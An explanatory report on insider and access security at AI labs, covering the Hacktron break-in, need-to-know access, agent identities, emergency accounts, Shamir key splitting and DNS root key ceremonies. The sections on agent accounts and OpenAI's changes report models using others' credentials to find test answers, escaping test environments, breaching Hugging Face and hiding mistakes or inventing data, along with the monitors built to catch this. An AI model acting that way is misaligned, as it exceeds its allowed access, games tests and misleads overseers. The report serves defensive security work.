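In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the number of people who could see its new algorithms and products. The company had sped up these changes after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had built the model partly by distillation. OpenAI grouped the staff of a secret project into a "tent". People working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, required fingerprints to enter certain rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

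These rules left much of OpenAI's code open to its engineers. Reuters' sources said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI's account and Reuters' may differ mainly over what counts as sensitive. A thief who copied the monorepo could not run OpenAI's models, but might still learn a good deal about how the company builds its systems.

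The size of the repository used to offer some protection. If it holds 50 million lines, a person reading ten lines a minute would need about 40 working years to read it, while 100 AI agents each reading 1,000 lines a minute would finish in a little over eight hours. The agents could also answer questions such as "which of these files changed just before the model improved?"

### Hacktron and the employees' ChatGPT accounts

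On 25 July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron AI took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They explain in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) that this also gave them access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An employee had connected Codex to GitHub, so the researchers could reach the monorepo through it. They opened one harmless pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone's approval, and then stopped.

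The researchers reached the repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, at first told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI had some grounds for complaint, because the researchers had started from an externally hosted forum that its reward programme excluded.

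An account that looks fairly harmless can therefore give access to much more than its owner expects. The researchers said they could in theory have reached GitHub, Slack and email, depending on what each employee had connected. A strong login on GitHub doesn't help when the request arrives through a connection GitHub already trusts. GitHub's log is unlikely to help much either, because the pull request came from an employee's Codex and was presumably recorded as that employee's work.

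In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, Plumb (2026) distinguishes what a coding agent can read from what it can change or merge. Companies commonly require a second engineer to approve a change before it goes into the main code, and this two-person approval could have caught a malicious pull request. Reading code usually requires no approval. If OpenAI had limited the employee's reading rights to a few projects, the same takeover would have exposed only those.

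### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent, and the allegations below are unproven.

Prosecutors allege that around 28 September he plugged an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it two days later. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that, according to investigators, he returned to the room on 5 October and inspected the area around the television. That day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the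 building.

The complaint also alleges that he prepared by asking an AI productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that he used the tool for about a month, until 16 September. Reuters, citing a court filing, describes it as a tool for OpenAI employees and says he used it to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Investigators attribute other questions, about building and hiding a recorder, to a chatbot account in his wife's name. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that they linked the account to him through identifiers it shared with his own.

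Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged recording. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

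If the allegations are true, the search tool made it easy for an engineer on the product team to find out where executives would be and whom they were meeting. Such a tool should answer only from documents the person asking is allowed to open, but this helps little if everyone can open nearly everything. The record of his questions is useful evidence now, but it would have been hard to act on in August because employees look up meeting rooms all the time. Repeated questions about executives' dealings with one foreign government are rarer, so an alert for those might have been practical.

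Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, so a lock that admitted only named people, or a routine search of the room before important meetings, would have been more useful than any control on documents, since file permissions have no effect on a microphone.

### The case for letting colleagues read widely

An engineer who can read another team's code can often fix a problem without waiting for that team. Suppose 1,000 engineers each need to look at something outside their own project twice a week, and each request for permission takes two hours. That is 4,000 hours of waiting a week, equal to the working time of 100 people. Engineers can do other work while they wait, so the real loss is smaller, but a company racing its competitors will notice it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

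Researchers also benefit from seeing each other's failures. Otherwise, a team may spend weeks and a lot of computing power on an idea a colleague has already tried. Many AI researchers come from universities, where they discussed their work openly, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. This is a plausible reason for openness, but neither company appears to have published figures on how many people leave or decline to join because of closed projects.

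There is better evidence that access helps people find mistakes. In a recent security sprint, OpenAI had more than 250 people examine over 100 service areas with its latest models, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company says defenders have two advantages over attackers, one of which is that they can give agents direct access to their code. However, a sprint is a specific, temporary task, so OpenAI could give people and agents broad read access for the sprint and withdraw it afterwards.

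The most serious argument for openness is that employees can raise safety concerns only about what they can see. If only the team running a dangerous test can see how it is monitored, the only people able to criticize the monitoring are those who have to meet the deadline. Frenkel and colleagues report that, months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. Knowing about the problem was not enough to get it fixed, but the employees could not have raised it otherwise. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

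Tighter access rules may discourage people from raising concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, at least two of them involved in safety research, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Some of it concerned work with an outside organisation that analyses AI models, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, which carries a BBC report. The BBC understood that the company had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Even so, colleagues who are unsure which documents are restricted may say nothing. A lab can reduce this risk by giving a few safety staff read access to all projects, with their access logged, and by telling everyone else who they can talk to about concerns with restricted work.

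### The case for need-to-know access

Under need-to-know access, employees can read only what their current work requires. This limits what a thief gets from one stolen account and how many accounts can expose a given project. For example, a lab might have 3,000 employees and 60 projects of equal size, with each person working on two projects and each account having a one in 1,000 chance of being taken over in a year. If everyone can read everything, all 3,000 accounts open every project, and the chance that someone could reach a particular project that year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With need-to-know access, only 100 accounts open that project, and the chance falls to about 9.5%.

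The calculation overstates the benefit of need-to-know access, because some administrators and managers will still be able to see most projects, and attackers will look for them. But the 2023 intrusion and the Hacktron break-in both fit its basic assumption. In each case, the outsider did not need to target someone with special access, because ordinary employees could already see the channels or the code.

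Research ideas are small enough to memorise, so a data limit doesn't protect them. Limiting who learns an idea is therefore one of the few controls that can work. RAND has separately studied how to protect such algorithmic insights.

Leaks are also easier to investigate when fewer people have access. If a training method leaks and 3,000 people could read it, the access log may show several hundred who did, most of them out of curiosity. If only 100 people had access, an investigator could talk to all of them. Need-to-know access doesn't stop someone who needs the material for their job. Linwei Ding's work at Google required some of the files he took.

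A lab can keep a monorepo and still restrict access to parts of it. In 2016 Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg of Google described a repository that most of the company's engineers could read, except for restricted files such as those containing its most valuable algorithms. Google also logged reads, so if someone added a secret by mistake, administrators could remove it and see who had already opened it. This arrangement keeps most of the speed that DePue cares about. The difficult part is deciding which files are valuable, and the lab has to revisit that decision when an obscure experiment turns into next year's model.

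The evidence from OpenAI supports restricting access to training methods, plans for unreleased models and hazardous test material. It gives much less support for restricting ordinary product code, where broad access is most useful, or safety findings, where secrecy can itself cause harm.

### Accounts for AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test used credentials that were not theirs while looking for test answers, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. When an agent does this, its actions are logged under the credential owner's name, as with a stolen password. Deterrence is also unreliable because an agent cannot be fired or jailed. Labs therefore need to give agents accounts that limit what they can do and record which agent took each action.

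The simplest arrangement is to let an agent work under the login of the employee who started it. This requires no setup, but nobody can tell from the log which actions were the employee's and which were the agent's, and the agent can reach everything the employee can. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. With that much access, a mistaken or disobedient agent could do as much damage as a dishonest employee, and would probably do it faster.

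**Giving each agent its own identity** solves the first problem. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a billing program. The lab's software creates an identity for the agent, and each log entry shows that identity, the task and the engineer's name. If the agent starts five helpers, each gets its own identity, with no more permissions than the agent that started it. An engineer who assigns ten such tasks a day would need 60 identities daily, or 15,000 in a 250-day working year, so software has to create and delete them automatically.

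**A named human owner** answers for the agent's permissions and can stop it. This gives investigators someone to call, though being the owner doesn't make the engineer guilty of whatever the agent does. The lab should record the owner when it creates the agent, because finding one later is hard. When OpenAI set up a system to assign security flaws to the teams responsible, staff at first had to look for the right team by hand. Even after improvements, teams accepted only 90.6% of the assignments. If the owner leaves the company, the lab must transfer the agent to a new owner or shut it down.

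**Short-lived permissions** limit how long a thief can use a leaked token. If a token that lasts 90 days leaks at a random moment, a thief has 45 days to use it on average, compared with 30 minutes for a token that lasts an hour. OpenAI's security agents work in environments that the company creates for each run and discards afterwards. But an agent that sends 1,000 requests a minute can send 60,000 in an hour, so the lab must also limit which files the token opens and whether it allows changes. OpenAI says that it increased its security agents' workload separately from their permission to make changes, and that people review consequential changes.

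**Records that the agent cannot alter** have to come from the systems it uses, not from its own summary of its work. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI systems sometimes hid their mistakes and made up data in the incidents the company has disclosed. The storage system or code repository should therefore write the log entry and send it to a separate machine, where neither the agent nor its owner has permission to delete anything.

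None of this prevents an agent from using somebody else's key if it finds one. The lab has to keep keys out of files that agents can read, tie each key to one machine where it can, and monitor what agents do. OpenAI now monitors internal use of Codex as well as the training and testing of its most advanced models. When it replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test.

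### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws. Three months later, it began making much more disruptive changes because it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI added protection and encryption for model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI did not say how it protects the weights or how many employees can still read them.

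On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A shared service is a program that many jobs rely on, such as one that supplies them with software, so an intruder who takes control of it may be able to move from one job to the others. OpenAI was also improving how it collected and monitored security logs, and was using its models to search its systems for excessive permissions.

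Under the August rules, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause within an hour could interrupt the copying of a two-terabyte weights file over a one-gigabit link, but it would come far too late to protect a password or a page of research notes.

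OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the requirements, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, so monitoring models that occupy 10,000 chips would take roughly another 2,000.

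The security work also took a lot of staff time. One of Reuters' sources said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. During the security sprint, the company told staff that the effort took precedence over everything except critical business operations.

A second pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new safeguards. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. A review of past activity then found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. The company has since disconnected its frontier training from the live internet and built a central control that can stop a research job's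 output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Most of these delays came from containing AI models, so they are little help in estimating how much delay closing more research to employees would cause. OpenAI has not published separate figures for the two kinds of delay. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements slow down releases, and it has complained about bearing such burdens alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

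OpenAI has also become more welcoming to outsiders who look for flaws. On 3 November it announced another security sprint, this time with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's Slack. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement, which says exceptional findings can now earn up to $172,000. That is about 26 times what OpenAI paid Hacktron.

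## Emergency accounts and split keys: keeping access when someone is missing

The fewer people who can open a system, the more likely that none of them will be available when it needs attention. In July 2008 only one person, Terry Childs, could administer the City of San Francisco's main computer network, and he refused to hand over the passwords.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Childs was the city's principal network engineer. From 2005 he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that eventually carried email, databases and internet access for most city departments. At first he shared the administrator password with his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, according to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013). When Ybanez returned from another assignment in the spring of 2007, the password no longer worked. Childs would not give him the new one because he feared Ybanez would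 pass it to management.

That May, a city department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Ybanez could not get in to help. Their manager, Herbert Tong, knew that the network now depended on Childs alone. But he needed Childs to finish the project and worried that Childs would work less if confronted. When Childs took longer leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove that he had not used them.

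The envelope was a good idea, but Tong could not tell whether the passwords inside were correct, and he no longer had it when he needed it. On 9 July 2008 city officials told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that did not work. Police arrested him three days later. On 21 July he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

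The network ran without an outage during those 12 days, but the city's staff could not diagnose faults, change settings or remove Childs as administrator. They postponed connecting two more departments. They also postponed maintenance on the data centre's power supply, because Childs had stored the main routers' settings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A power cut could have disrupted the network for days.

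The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 of staff time. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user. He received a four-year prison sentence and an order to repay almost $1.5 million, and the appeal court upheld both.

Childs said he was protecting the network from careless managers. Officials gave his argument some support by asking him to reveal the passwords over a speakerphone while other people listened, which three experts at the trial called unwise. CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* reports that prosecutors later included 137 group usernames and passwords in a court filing. But a poor handover procedure is a reason to write a better one, and Childs had refused to share access with his own assistant more than a year earlier.

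In principle, a system's only administrator is accountable for every change, because no one else could have made it. Childs had weakened that accountability by installing modems that let him enter the network without leaving a record. Within days of regaining control, the city gave several engineers access and stored a backup of the settings where they could reach it.

### Why teams share passwords

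Someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, even before illness and holidays, so if only one person holds a server's password, most failures will happen when that person is off duty. A shared password lets a colleague log in at those times, and also if the holder resigns or, like Childs, falls out with the employer.

Individual logins with group permissions also solve most of these problems, but only as long as people can log in. Microsoft, whose Entra ID service handles employee logins for many organisations, lists several ways every administrator can be locked out at once. The login provider may fail, a phone network outage may block the text messages people use as a second proof of identity, or the last administrator may leave.

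A lab can lock itself out through careful security. Suppose it replaces all standing access with approval for each request, much as Anthropic requires for its weights. If the lab has named no approvers, Entra ID falls back on the administrators whose powers are currently active. If there are none, nobody can approve any requests.

### Emergency accounts

An emergency account is useful only if it doesn't depend on the systems or people that have failed. Microsoft recommends at least two, each with the highest level of administrator rights, so that losing one credential doesn't lock the organisation out.

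It advises against linking these accounts to any individual or to an employee's phone. An account tied to one administrator could become unusable when that person is ill, and the lab might delete it as a matter of routine when they leave. The emergency account should also use a different kind of credential from the one administrators use every day. If they normally approve logins on a phone app, it should use a physical security key.

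Several other recommendations contradict normal security practice. The account keeps its powers permanently, its credential doesn't expire, and the organisation exempts it from rules that block logins. A rule that only company-managed laptops may log in is usually sensible, but it would block emergency access if the system that manages the laptops failed. A program that removes unused accounts would delete the emergency account, because it is almost never used.

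An emergency account is very powerful and has few automatic checks, so its security depends on where the credential is kept and how quickly people notice its use. Microsoft advises keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places that several administrators know, and changing the combinations when someone with access leaves. Every login should alert other administrators.

The organisation should test the accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that organisations that don't may find out during a crisis that the credential has expired, the account is disabled or the alert doesn't work. If the passwords in Tong's envelope were wrong, a test would have revealed it. Testing two accounts every quarter produces only eight expected alerts a year, so someone can investigate any others.

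Microsoft also offers the option of giving each administrator a separate emergency account. This identifies the user directly and lets people respond from home. But a team of five administrators would then have five powerful accounts exempt from the usual rules, each with a credential kept in a different place. For a lab that holds model weights, two credentials in safes are probably easier to protect, provided someone can reach a safe at night.

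### Tracing an account that names nobody

The login system records only that "emergency-1" logged in. To find out who used it, a lab needs evidence from outside that system.

Suppose the security key for emergency-1 is in a numbered, tamper-evident bag inside a safe. At 02:10 the login provider fails. An engineer drives to the office, opens the safe with a colleague, and writes both names, the time, the bag's number and the reason in a sign-out book. At 02:55 she breaks the seal and logs in, and the other administrators receive a text message. When she finishes, they put the key in a new bag and record its number.

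The seal shows whether someone has taken the key, the book records who said they took it, and the alert shows when the account was used. A reviewer learns most by comparing all three.

| Seal | Sign-out book | Alert | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Names entered | Sent | Declared use, with a person to ask about it |
| Broken | Blank | Sent | Someone who can open the safe used the key secretly |
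| Intact | Blank | Sent | Someone has another credential for the account |
| Broken | Names entered | None | Nobody logged in, or the alert failed |

The book shows who took the key, but she could hand it to someone else. Having the colleague stay for the whole session, or recording the screen, provides much of the missing evidence of who used it. This also helps meet the payment card industry's condition that every action on a shared account be attributable to an individual.

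An emergency account should trigger an alert at login, before the user can switch the alert off, and should have no control over the machine that stores the logs. Email is a poor choice for the alert if the administrators read it through the login provider that has just failed.

Microsoft advises reviewing each use of an emergency account to establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person did only what the situation required. Reviewers should look especially for new administrator accounts and extra credentials, which an intruder could use to return after the key is back in its bag. If the bag held a written password instead of a security key, the lab must change the password after every use.

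These records are reliable only if people follow the procedure, even during an emergency in the middle of the night. They also mostly provide evidence after the fact, and one person with the key can do a great deal of damage before colleagues can respond to a text alert.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's method

A lab can prevent one person from acting alone by splitting the secret. Giving each of two people half of a password weakens it badly. A random password of 16 letters and digits has 62¹⁶ possibilities, but someone who holds eight of the characters has only 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, left to try. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all takes two and a half days. If either person loses their half, the other has to guess it in the same way to regain access.

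In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method without either weakness. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder, so 20 becomes 3. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number from 0 to 16, in this case 3, as the slope of a line:

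f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 17)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 13.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 16.

If holders 1 and 2 meet, they see that the line rises by 3 in one step, so its value one step before 10 is 7. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 in two steps, which is also 3 per step, and get 7 as well.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 12 with a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which also leaves 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all 17 remain equally likely, and a faster computer couldn't narrow them down. The same is true of holders 2 and 3, each alone, because 17 is prime.

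To require three holders instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola, which three points determine. In general, a threshold of *k* holders needs a curve with *k* − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here *s* is the secret and *p* is a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. For a 32-byte encryption key, *p* is very large and each share is about as long as the key.

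The basic method doesn't detect a wrong share. If holder 3 submits 15 instead of 16, holders 1 and 3 calculate a secret of 16, which looks just as valid as 7. They will find out that something is wrong when the key fails to open the file, but they won't know which of them submitted the wrong share. If a third share doesn't fit on the same line as the other two, at least one of the three is wrong. Fingerprints of each share, recorded at the start, can show which one.

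If holder 1 leaves, the lab can split the same secret along a new random line, and the old share won't combine with the new ones. But two former holders who kept their old shares can still recover the secret, 7. To prevent this, the lab has to replace the secret and re-encrypt whatever it protects.

### Rebuilding a key or approving its use

When holders combine their shares, the complete key exists on some computer, at least briefly. Anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and use it again without the holders' consent. If a lab splits the key to its weights among five people and rebuilds it on an engineer's laptop, one person may have the whole key from then on. The record of the meeting shows who contributed shares, but not who used a copy of the key a month later.

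Joint approval lets the holders authorise an action without ever receiving the key. A lab can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs encryption or signing internally. The device acts only after enough holders have inserted their cards, so each activation needs a new quorum, and it can log each use. The lab must trust the device and keep a spare, because the key is lost if the only device breaks.

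Joint approval can also work without the complete key existing anywhere. Each holder uses their share of the key to calculate part of the result, and software combines the parts. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used this method to count votes in its 2025 election.

Rebuilding suits a secret that a lab hopes never to need, such as the key to an offline backup, because the lab can replace the key after using it. Joint approval is better for a signing key that the lab uses every month. Emergency accounts are for cases where neither method helps much, such as when servers crash at night and an engineer needs access in ten minutes.

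### How many holders to choose

Suppose each holder is reachable 90% of the time and has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, meaning an attacker obtains that person's password or share. If these events are independent, the usual *k*-of-*n* formula gives these results.

| Arrangement | Access succeeds | Secret exposed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 2% |
| One password known to five people | 99.999% | 9.6% |
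| Any 2 of 3 shares | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| All 5 of 5 shares | 59% | less than 0.000001% |

Suppose a key is split among three people, any two of whom can use it together, and each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of access is the chance that all three are reachable plus the chance that exactly two are, or 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

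The shared password is almost always available, which explains its popularity. But it is about 1,200 times as likely to be exposed as a key split so that any three of five holders can use it. With the split key, the team fails to gather enough holders about once in every 116 attempts. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile for a backup key, but not for access to a system that people must repair immediately.

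A split key also gives less accountability than it appears to. If someone secretly uses a key that requires three of five shares, at least three holders or their shares were involved, but there are ten possible groups of three. Requiring all five shares leaves only one possible group, but the holders can then get in only 59% of the time. A lab that uses a lower threshold can identify which shares were used by keeping a sign-out book for them or using a device that logs which cards it reads.

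The IACR chose the strictest design, which required all three election trustees to take part in decryption, so that no two of them could secretly work out the result or read individual votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, then permanently lost his key. The association could not complete the decryption, according to its explanation quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and had to hold the election again.

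heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 design fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 design about 0.03%. The association is switching to 2 of 3, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), which also reports that Yung resigned as trustee. Accountability worked well throughout, since the election page showed whose key was missing, but knowing the name did not bring back the votes.

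### When failures come together

In practice, key holders are not independent of one another. They fly to the same conference, use the same phone network and keep their shares on laptops managed by the same software.

Suppose each of five holders is reachable 90% of the time overall, but 5% of the time something makes all five unreachable at once. The chance of assembling three of them is then 94.9%, compared with 99.1% if their absences were independent. Adding more holders who could be made unreachable by the same event hardly helps, because the chance can't rise above 95%. The lab would do better to find one holder in another city who doesn't attend the same events.

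Shared weaknesses matter even more for theft. If all the shares are on laptops managed by the same software, and an intruder has a 0.5% chance each year of taking over that software, the risk of exposure is at least 0.5%, more than 60 times the 0.008% in the table. Shares kept on paper or on cards in different safes would not be exposed by that intrusion.

Key holders in different countries and organisations are less likely to conspire or to lose their shares in the same fire, but a travel ban can keep all of them away. The people who look after the master key of the internet's address system faced this problem in 2020.

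### The key ceremonies for the DNS root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the addresses it returns. Each signature depends on a key that is authenticated by a key at a higher level, and the root key-signing key is at the top. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages this key through its IANA functions.

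Replacing the root key is slow because computers around the world must first add the new key to the ones they trust. The current key appeared in the DNS in early 2025, but ICANN did not start signing with it until 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN completed the switch as planned and is assessing reports of some affected systems. Because replacement takes so long, ICANN has good reason to guard the key heavily.

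Copies of the key are stored in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers must not work for ICANN or the companies involved in running the root. The same public document gives the PIN for every officer's card as 11223344, so the PIN adds almost no security beyond control of the cards.

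Each card stays at the site in a safe deposit box inside a safe, and the officer takes the box's metal key home. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) explains that opening a box also takes a second key, held by the ceremony administrator. Other employees know the safes' combinations, and the administrator can enter the safe room only with a witness. ICANN's staff can't open the box without the officer unless they drill it.

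Seven other people hold shares of a master key that protects the backups, and any five can rebuild it after a disaster. The higher threshold is reasonable because these holders should rarely need to meet, whereas the crypto officers are needed about four times a year. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, and a similar check might have helped the IACR.

At these meetings, called key ceremonies, participants follow a written script while cameras stream the event and internal and outside witnesses watch each step. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, and the logs of both the signing computer and the security module for the ceremony of 30 April 2026, so anyone can see who was present and what they did. According to Davies (2020), in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, the design aims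 above all to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key it knows someone has accessed.

Ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. When they don't, the administrator may improvise, and the participants record the departure as an exception. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the Latin American internet registry, said that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without an exception. Recording small departures openly is better than hiding them, and it hasn't stopped the root key from passing its audits. Auditors use "exception" to mean a control that failed, and IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth audit in a row without one.

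A ceremony takes months to plan and an afternoon to carry out, which would be too slow for daily work. It is practical because each one normally produces signatures for the following three months, so the key can stay locked away between ceremonies and a delay does no immediate harm.

That margin proved useful on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, when a safe would not open because its lock had failed. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling it out, while the organisers worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home. Having seven officers did not help, because they all depended on the contents of the same safes. The ceremony took place four days late, about six weeks before anyone needed its signatures. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) noted that the ceremony could have moved to the other site if necessary.

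The pandemic was harder to deal with because it kept the officers away from both sites. If each of seven officers has a 90% chance of being able to travel, the chance that at least three are available is 99.98%. If border closures reduce each officer's chance to 20%, the chance of having at least three drops to about 15%. Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions, wrote in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) that spreading roles around the world was "basically your worst enemy" in such a situation. ICANN had planned for ceremonies without enough officers but had not defined exactly when those plans would apply.

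In March 2020 ICANN asked the technical community about several options, including using the officers' cards in their absence. Myasoedov (2020) replied that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. He had a point, because requiring three officers is valuable because they are outsiders whom ICANN can't order to cooperate. If ICANN's employees hold the cards, the device still requires three cards, but one employer controls all of them.

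ICANN nevertheless went ahead, with its board's approval. Four officers sent their credentials to four different employees in the Los Angeles area. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people would be in the building. The absent officers took part by video and could interrupt. The Register (2020) called the plan far from perfect but the best ICANN could do in the circumstances.

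The participants also signed nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to repeat the exercise that year. A thief could misuse signatures made so far ahead, so ICANN held back the later ones and released them three months at a time.

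## What published standards and laws require of labs

ICANN publishes the rules for its key ceremonies and has auditors check that it follows them. AI labs have mostly written their own rules on access to weights and can change them, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its promise about insiders. Since 2024, outside researchers have proposed common standards that are detailed but voluntary. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have added legal duties, though the laws leave most of the detail to the labs.

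### RAND's five security levels

Most of this work uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies and most of the others from national security agencies and the security industry. It collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level on the scale is a list of defences against one of those classes.

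| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on reaching the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Individual accounts, and a log of which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, no persistent access, caps on the number of people |
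| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network and supervision of everyone who enters |

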